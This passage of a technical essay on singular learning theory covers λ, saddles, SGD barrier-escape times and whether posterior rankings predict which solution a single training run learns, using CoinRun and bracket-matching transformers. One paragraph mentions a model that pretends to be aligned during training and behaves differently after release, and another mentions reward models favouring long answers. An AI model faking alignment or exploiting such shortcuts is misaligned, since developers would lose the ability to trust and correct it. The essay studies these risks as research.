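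The order is the same in both settings, but the second sample size is about 4.5 times the first, while the second training time is only 1.8 times the first. This is because, for a fixed rise in λ, n/log n grows as 1/s², while training time grows roughly as 1/s.

Even with fresh batches, no single conversion between training time and sample size works for both modes, as the last column shows. Starting from a₀ = 0.000001 would roughly double both training times without changing either sample size. Adding a third layer with k units would almost triple the first training time and also leave λ unchanged. Doubling the standard deviation of the label noise moves the crossings to about 189 and 740, but it doesn't change the average gradient on fresh data or the noiseless training time.

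With a fixed dataset of 100 points, the formula favours the one-mode model over the two-mode model by about 37 to 1. In this run, gradient descent first learns the strong mode, which brings it to the solution the posterior prefers. Unless someone stops training in time, it then learns the weaker mode and eventually fits noise in the sample as well.

The order of learning can also differ from the posterior's if the modes have similar strengths. Levine plots a loss curve for strengths of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, with starting values chosen so that the loss falls in four separate steps. In the 5 × 5 illustration, posterior mass would instead jump once, near n = 21, from the model with no modes to the model with all four. The models with one, two or three modes never rank first, because each extra mode adds less to λ than the one before (4.5, then 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5) but reduces the loss by almost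 as much.

The asymptotic formula isn't reliable at sample sizes this small, but the skipping doesn't depend on the sample being small. More label noise would move the crossing to a larger n, and the same three models would still never rank first.

### What λ means at a saddle

On a staircase like this, training pauses at saddles, where λ has no proper value. Some parameters near a saddle have a lower loss than the saddle itself. They fall within the tolerance ε however small it is, so the volume that defines λ doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. With one mode and two weights, the saddle is at u = v = 0, and the loss is lower wherever uv is small and positive, which is half of any small neighbourhood.

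The sampling estimator has the same trouble, which is why it gave negative values at some squares in the toy autoencoder.

In September 2026, Levine posed an open problem about this, called *Opposing staircases*. The problem is to find a quantity that can replace λ at the saddle where a deep linear network has learned its k strongest modes, compute it at each saddle, and prove or refute that it increases as the loss decreases. As a first check, Levine suggests running the estimator of Lau and colleagues along a simulated staircase.

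Levine also offers a candidate, which is to count the nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and use the exponent at which their volume shrinks. The two-weight example is small enough to try it on, and there the candidate goes the wrong way:

- At the saddle, the condition is roughly |uv| ≤ ε/s. The area scales as ε · log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1.
- At the minimum, where uv = s, the condition is |s − uv| ≤ √(2ε), and the exponent is 1/2.

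Larger linear networks have a related problem. Every neighbourhood of a saddle contains points with nonzero gradient and the same loss as the saddle. Around such a point, the parameters whose loss is within ε of that value form a band with thickness proportional to ε. The exponent therefore can't exceed 1 at any saddle, however many modes the network has learned. In the 5 × 5 example with two hidden units, the candidate would stay at or below 1 through both saddles and then jump to λ = 8 at the minimum, so it would not rise in clear steps. A different quantity may still climb in the way Levine describes.

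### Waiting to cross a barrier

A saddle delays a training run, but a path of decreasing loss leads away from it. If a better solution lies in a separate basin, the loss has to rise before the run can reach it, and only noise can cause that rise.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, worked out how long this takes. They treat the critical points of the loss as the nodes of a graph. Moving downhill from one to the next costs nothing. Moving uphill costs 2ΔL/σ², where ΔL is the climb and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. In the simplest case, with one barrier to cross and equal noise in every direction, the average number of steps is roughly

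exp(2ΔL / (ησ²))

With a barrier of 0.05, a noise variance of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the exponent is 10 and the wait is about 22,000 steps. Halving the learning rate to 0.005 doubles the exponent to 20 and raises the wait to about 485 million steps, so a run of a million steps would have about a 0.2% chance of crossing. The posterior odds depend on neither the barrier nor the learning rate, so they could favour the far side by 1,000 to 1 in both cases.

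When there are more than two basins, the average time to reach the global minimum depends more on the deepest basin a run can get stuck in than on the shortest route. Azizian and colleagues tested this on a standard two-dimensional function with three basins. Runs started in the middle basin, between the global minimum and a third basin deeper than the middle one. Some went straight to the global minimum. Others fell into the third basin first, and the time they took to escape it made up most of the average. Over 500 runs at each learning rate η, the average time grew exponentially with 1/η, at close to the predicted rate. A run that avoided the third basin could be far quicker than the average.

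This analysis assumes some noise in every direction at every point. Batch noise can violate that assumption, as it does at a pentagon whose sixth feature is firmly off, and the wait may then never end. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites a related result by Wang and Jacot that SGD's noise cannot move a deep linear network from a lower-rank solution to a higher-rank one, although Langevin noise can.

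Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, let the noise vary with the curvature of the loss, which is closer to real SGD. Their escape time is

(2π/|H_b|) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (q/H_a + (1 − q)/|H_b|)]

H_a and H_b are the curvatures along the escape route at the minimum and at the saddle, B is the batch size, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. Dividing by η gives the number of steps. The table uses a barrier of 0.01, q = 1/2 and |H_b| = 1.

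| Batch size | Learning rate | Curvature at the minimum | Average steps to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.2 | 1 | 770 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 1 | 38,000 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 930,000 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 1 | 23 million |

Xie and colleagues simulated 100 escapes at each setting, on a ten-dimensional test function and in small networks trained on four real datasets. The logarithm of the escape rate changed with batch size, learning rate and curvature as the formula predicts. The formula uses a quadratic approximation at the minimum and the saddle, so it doesn't cover strongly degenerate minima. But it suggests that the escape time grows without limit as a minimum gets flatter along the escape route. This agrees with the earlier polynomial models where SGD got stuck at degenerate minima.

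Barriers also slow samplers that are meant to follow the posterior. Langevin sampling from the ordinary posterior uses the total loss, nLₙ, so barrier height grows in proportion to n. A barrier of 0.005 in average loss multiplies the time needed to cross it by about 150 at n = 1,000 and by about 485 million at n = 4,000. More data can therefore increase a distant solution's posterior probability while making that solution harder to reach. A similar effect may explain why most of Chen and colleagues' chains stayed near the 5⁺-gon at n = 4,000.

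Barriers are one possible reason why the transformers above the task-diversity threshold never left ridge regression, but nobody has measured a barrier there.

### Do free-energy differences predict transition times?

For Langevin noise, Xie and colleagues' theory implies that the free-energy difference between two basins determines the ratio of the times a run stays in them, but not how long either stay lasts. If basins A and B are joined by one saddle, the time to leave each depends on the height and curvature of that saddle. These terms cancel when we divide one time by the other, leaving the ratio of the posterior probabilities of A and B. The crossing can still take a hundred steps in one landscape and a billion in another, even if the two basins have the same free energies in both landscapes.

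Lakkapragada tested whether the difference predicts the time anyway. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the rate of a reaction to the energy barrier it has to cross. Lakkapragada put the difference between the end points in place of the barrier:

r ∝ exp(β_eff · ΔF)

Here r is the number of training steps between two states, ΔF is the difference in their free energies, and β_eff is a constant that depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

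The first test used grokking on addition modulo 53. Each of 500 networks trained on a random 40% of the possible sums, and Lakkapragada estimated λ before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked. The line fitted to log r against ΔF sloped downward with a low R², so ΔF accounted for little of the variation in timing. Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as consistent with the hypothesis, but it is hard to reconcile with the equation, which gives a positive slope unless β_eff is negative.

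The slope is also hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the analysis excluded the 332 networks that didn't grok, including any that would have grokked later, so the longest waits are missing. Second, the free energies are noisy. With about 1,124 training examples, an error of 1 in λ changes ΔF by about 7.

The second test used 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, of 4,500 iterations each. Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve and counted a transition wherever the loss dropped by at least 10% of its total decrease. This time the fitted line sloped upward, and the transition times fell into three clusters, which may be an artifact of the detection method. A simpler method without smoothing gave a downward slope. Lakkapragada calls the experiment inconclusive.

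Neither test measured a barrier, and Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating free-energy barriers as future work. Without barrier measurements, a weak correlation is hard to interpret. The end points may have little influence on timing, or differences between barriers may hide their influence.

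## If two solutions fit the training data equally well, does the ranking say which one a single run will pick?

No, the ranking gives at most the probability of each solution, and only if SGD finds them in the same proportions as the posterior. This matters most when two solutions agree on every training example but behave differently elsewhere, because neither the training loss nor a test on similar data shows which one a network has learned.

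The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but headed to the right. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which differs from a capability failure, such as can happen when a change in contrast corrupts what the agent sees.

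*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the more worrying example of a model that only pretends to be aligned with what its developers want. During training it behaves just like an aligned model, and the difference appears only after release.

If the losses and constants are equal, the posterior odds are n raised to the difference in λ. The table shows the odds in favour of the solution with the lower λ.

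| Difference in λ | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If "go right" has the lower λ, a Bayesian therefore becomes increasingly certain of it as data arrive, even though the coin was on the right in every training level. The certainty comes entirely from how the network's parameters express the two policies.

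### One network and an average of many

Suppose the posterior gives 90% probability to "go right" and 10% to "go to the coin". If SGD drew networks exactly from this posterior, one run in ten, on average, would produce a network that goes to the coin on every level, and the rest would produce networks that go right on every level. Someone who trained ten networks would have a 35% chance of never seeing one that goes to the coin.

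A Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior instead. When the coin is on the left, the average gives "right" a probability of 0.9 and "left" a probability of 0.1. An agent that always took the more likely action would go right every time, but one that sampled actions from these probabilities would drift right with occasional steps back, which neither policy does. Watanabe's λ/n formula for expected excess loss applies to this average, not to a single network.

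The average's one advantage is that a probability of 0.9 reveals disagreement among well-fitting networks, whereas a single network can be completely confident in either answer. This advantage shrinks as n grows. At odds of 1,000 to 1, the average is almost as confident as a single network.

Averaging can also do worse than a single network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain an earlier result with ResNet-20, an image classifier. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single network trained by SGD with a penalty on large weights. On heavily pixelated images, the average was right 44% of the time and the single network was right 69% of the time.

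The explanation is easiest to see with MNIST, where the corners of every image are black. The weights from the corner pixels have no effect on the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random weights there. In the single network, the penalty drives these weights to zero. If noise brightens the corners at test time, the sampled networks multiply it by random weights and pass the result to the next layer, while the single network multiplies it by zero. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever the training inputs have a linear dependency, meaning that some weighted sum of the input features is the same for every training example.

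This is a problem for the ranking too. Each of these weights is a free direction and adds nothing to λ. Networks where these weights are random can therefore belong to the same phase, and have the same λ, as networks where they are zero, even though the two treat noisy images differently. Knowing which phase a run ends in isn't enough to predict its off-distribution behaviour if networks in that phase behave differently.

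One can also train several networks and keep one. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) contrasts these diversification methods with ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks. To choose well, one needs to know which behaviour one wants and have inputs on which the networks disagree.

### What a forecast for one run would need

To turn the ranking into a forecast for one run, we would need to:

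- estimate λ for both solutions;
- know the constants in their free energies, or know that they are too small to matter;
- show that training can reach both solutions from its starting point;
- show that SGD weights the two solutions as the posterior does.

Researchers can already estimate λ, at least roughly, but they first need a trained network of each kind. To tell the kinds apart, they usually have to test the networks on inputs where the solutions disagree. Small errors in the estimates matter a great deal when the solutions have equal loss, and even in the toy autoencoder one estimate was off by 1.4.

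The constants have much less support, because the studies of transformers and agents didn't measure them. Suppose "go right" has a λ 0.5 lower and a constant 10 higher than "go to the coin". It then ranks above "go to the coin" only after about 485 million data points.

Whether SGD can reach both solutions depends on the task. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes end points with zero training error that form separate clusters, with higher loss on the paths that interpolate between them. SGD moves between valleys less often as training proceeds, because the landscape gets flatter and the noise weaker, so the valley a run ends in may be fixed early. The loss barriers between clusters are weaker evidence of separation than they seem, because a path around them may exist, though SGD would still have to find it.

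The evidence on SGD's weighting is mixed. Mingard and colleagues found rough agreement with the posterior for the most common functions, but two recent papers give examples where SGD selects by a different rule:

- *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model whose best solutions have a wide range of sharpness. SGD always ends at one particular sharpness, whereas a posterior with a smooth prior would spread over a range. If the label noise is equal in all directions, SGD picks the flattest solution.
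- *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a two-dimensional training loss with two minima. One is deeper and broader but generalises poorly. SGD converges to the other, where the gradient varies less between samples.

In the second example, the minimum that SGD avoids has the better fit and the larger volume, so a posterior with a flat prior would give it more probability. The examples use small, constructed landscapes, so they show that SGD can depart from the posterior, but not how often it does so in large networks.

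### Changing λ to change the outcome

In January 2026, Wang and Murfet reported the most direct test so far. They altered the training data to change the λ of two competing solutions, then counted how often new networks learned each one.

The task comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. A transformer reads a string of brackets and labels it true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

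- Nested accepts a string only if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one.
- Equal-Count accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, in any order.

The string "())(" passes Equal-Count and fails Nested. The training data contain no strings like this, so the two rules agree on every training example. Testing a network on these strings shows which rule it has learned. A network that follows Nested rejects them all and scores 1, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them all and scores 0.

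Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but on the disputed strings they formed distinct clusters, one for each rule. The outcome depended on depth, weight decay and the random seed. With weight decay, three-layer networks followed Equal-Count more often and two-layer networks followed Nested more often. This difference between depths is compatible with a preference for small λ, because λ also depends on the architecture, but the study didn't estimate λ.

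Some one-layer networks without weight decay formed a third cluster, which followed a rule that Li and colleagues hadn't built into the task. These networks accepted a disputed string if it began with an opening bracket. This rule gets half the false strings in the training data wrong, so the networks can't have used it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule survives from early in training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A forecast based on comparing only the two intended rules would miss this outcome.

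Wang and Murfet started from 30 of these networks. For each network, they estimated how λ would change if each of 1,024 training strings were given more weight. They call this a susceptibility, and they estimate it from how the loss on that string and the overall loss vary together during Langevin sampling. They then looked for the strings whose susceptibility differed most between the three networks closest to Nested, which scored about 0.91, and the three closest to Equal-Count, which scored between 0 and 0.11.

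Two types of false string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to be ahead in the running count for more of the string than opening brackets are. For each type, Wang and Murfet built a modified training set by replacing many of the 100,000 false strings with copies of new strings of that type. Both rules still label every string correctly, so they fit the modified training data equally well.

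They estimated λ for 15 of the existing networks on all three training sets. They then trained 100 new three-layer networks on each set, one for each combination of 10 random seeds and 10 orderings of the data.

| Training set | Change in λ from the original data | Mean score on disputed strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
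| Almost Equal | Fell for both, and further for Nested | 0.497 |

On the Almost Nested data, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. On the Almost Equal data, more networks learned Nested than on the original data. Both times, more networks learned the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's.

For the second change in λ, Wang and Murfet chose the almost equal strings to raise the λ of Equal-Count, but λ fell for every network. They suggest that the change to the data was too large for their method, which assumes very small changes. Their prediction about outcomes still counts as a success because they made it before retraining, but it was right partly for the wrong reason.

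The experiment also can't show that λ caused the shift. Replacing training strings changes λ, but it also changes the gradients and possibly the order of learning. A fourth training set that replaced as many strings but left the gap in λ unchanged would have helped to separate these effects.

The size of the shift is harder to reconcile with the posterior. With 200,000 training strings, a change of 1 in the gap between the two λ values multiplies the posterior odds by 200,000. On the original data, about a third of the networks seem to have learned Nested, judging by the mean score. If SGD followed the posterior and the constants were equal, the two λ values would have to be within about 0.06 of each other, and the shift on the Almost Equal data would correspond to a change of less than 0.1 in the gap. If the true change was much larger, SGD responded far more weakly than the posterior predicts.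 The experiment therefore supports using λ to predict the direction of a shift, but it doesn't confirm the odds formula.

The ranking does not predict which solution an individual run will find. The 100 networks trained on the original data had the same architecture and training strings, so the ranking was the same for all of them. Most learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested, depending on the seed and the order of the data.

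Looking inside a trained network gives more information about that run. Li and colleagues found that some attention heads track the places where a string breaks the nesting rule. Networks whose heads did this on ordinary training strings were more likely to follow Nested on the disputed strings. But the heads may not be the cause, because when Li and colleagues made these heads attend equally to all earlier brackets, networks with the most common type of tracking head followed Nested more closely than before.

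### Does a small λ favour the right solution?

Joar Skalse argues that a preference for small λ doesn't by itself explain why neural networks learn good solutions. One also has to explain why the functions with small λ are the ones people would consider sensible guesses. That depends on how the network's parameters map to functions, and a different mapping could favour bad guesses.

Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² and so on, with each term adding one more factor. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1) perfectly. Skalse calls the constant function the simplest guess but claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more parameters can vary freely near it.

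The claim about λ is wrong for this example. With one data point at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ changes that sum at the same rate everywhere, so λ is 1/2 at every perfect fit. But the general point holds for other models. In Lau and colleagues' example, a random lookup table has a lower λ than the identity function.

Murfet agreed that one can build such models, but replied that λ measures complexity relative to a particular model and isn't meant to measure how simple a function is in itself.

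Murfet also separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from problems such as the gap between SGD and the posterior. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. He said the theory is far from answering this, although it reduces the question to why networks have low λ on such data. Skalse agreed that this stated the criticism exactly. Skalse considers SGD quite similar to Bayesian sampling in practice, while Murfet sees a larger gap.

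Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the map from parameters to functions. He argued that λ depends on that map, as well as on the data and the prior, and that it determines how well a Bayesian predicts new data. He is correct, but this doesn't explain why the map should give sensible functions a small λ.

Neither reply helps with the coin example. The λ/n result concerns new data from the same source as the training data, and both policies do equally well on levels with the coin at the right. Levine points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut that matches it only on the training data.

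The preference could favour shortcuts. Wang and Murfet suggest that "go to the corner" may be simpler for a network to represent than "go to the cheese", and that reward models (networks trained to score another model's answers) may learn to give long answers higher scores for a similar reason. In the mouse experiment, the corner policy had a much lower estimated λ than the policy that finds the cheese anywhere. Those estimates come from training with the cheese in varied places, so the gap could differ if the cheese were always in the corner.

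### Levine's one-dimensional coin problem

In September 2026, Levine posed a version of the coin game that is small enough to study mathematically. The agent and the coin are on a line, and a network learns by gradient descent to imitate optimal play. In a fraction ε of training episodes, the coin is in a random position. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network follows "move right" in a state where the two policies disagree.

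For linear policies, Levine reports that the answer is a theorem. The way the inputs encode the game decides the policy, and the starting weights don't. A small example with ε = 0 shows how this can happen. Let d be +1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and let the agent move right when the score

w₁ + s·w₂·d

is positive. The fixed number s sets how large the coin signal is in the input. In training, d is always +1 and "right" is always correct, so each gradient step adds a positive multiple of (1, s) to the weights (w₁, w₂). With the logistic loss, the steps get smaller but the weights grow without limit. Once these multiples add up to G, the score with the coin on the left is

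(starting score) + G(1 − s²)

If s is 0.5, the score eventually becomes positive and the agent goes right, away from the coin. If s is 2, the score becomes negative and the agent goes to the coin. The starting weights have a lasting effect only if s is exactly 1.

λ can't separate the two policies in this example. The training loss depends only on w₁ + s·w₂, and for every value of that sum, some weights give "go right" and others give "go to the coin". A Bayesian with a standard normal prior would still come to prefer the same policy as gradient descent, but the preference would come from the prior.

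If ε is above zero, the policies no longer fit equally well, and the crossing equation applies. Suppose the policies disagree in one episode out of 2,000, "go right" loses 3 units of log probability each time, and the λ of "go to the coin" is higher by 5. With equal constants, "go to the coin" overtakes "go right" at about 35,000 episodes. By then, the training data contain only about 17 episodes in which the policies disagree. A few well-chosen examples can therefore reverse the Bayesian ranking, but this doesn't show that SGD would switch at the same point.

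In a two-layer network, the gradient for each weight also depends on the weights in the other layer, so the starting weights can affect which input the trained network relies on. Levine notes that, under certain assumptions about convergence, the standard infinite-width limits give the same answer as the linear case. For networks of finite width, the problem is open for every ε, including zero, even with only two hidden units.
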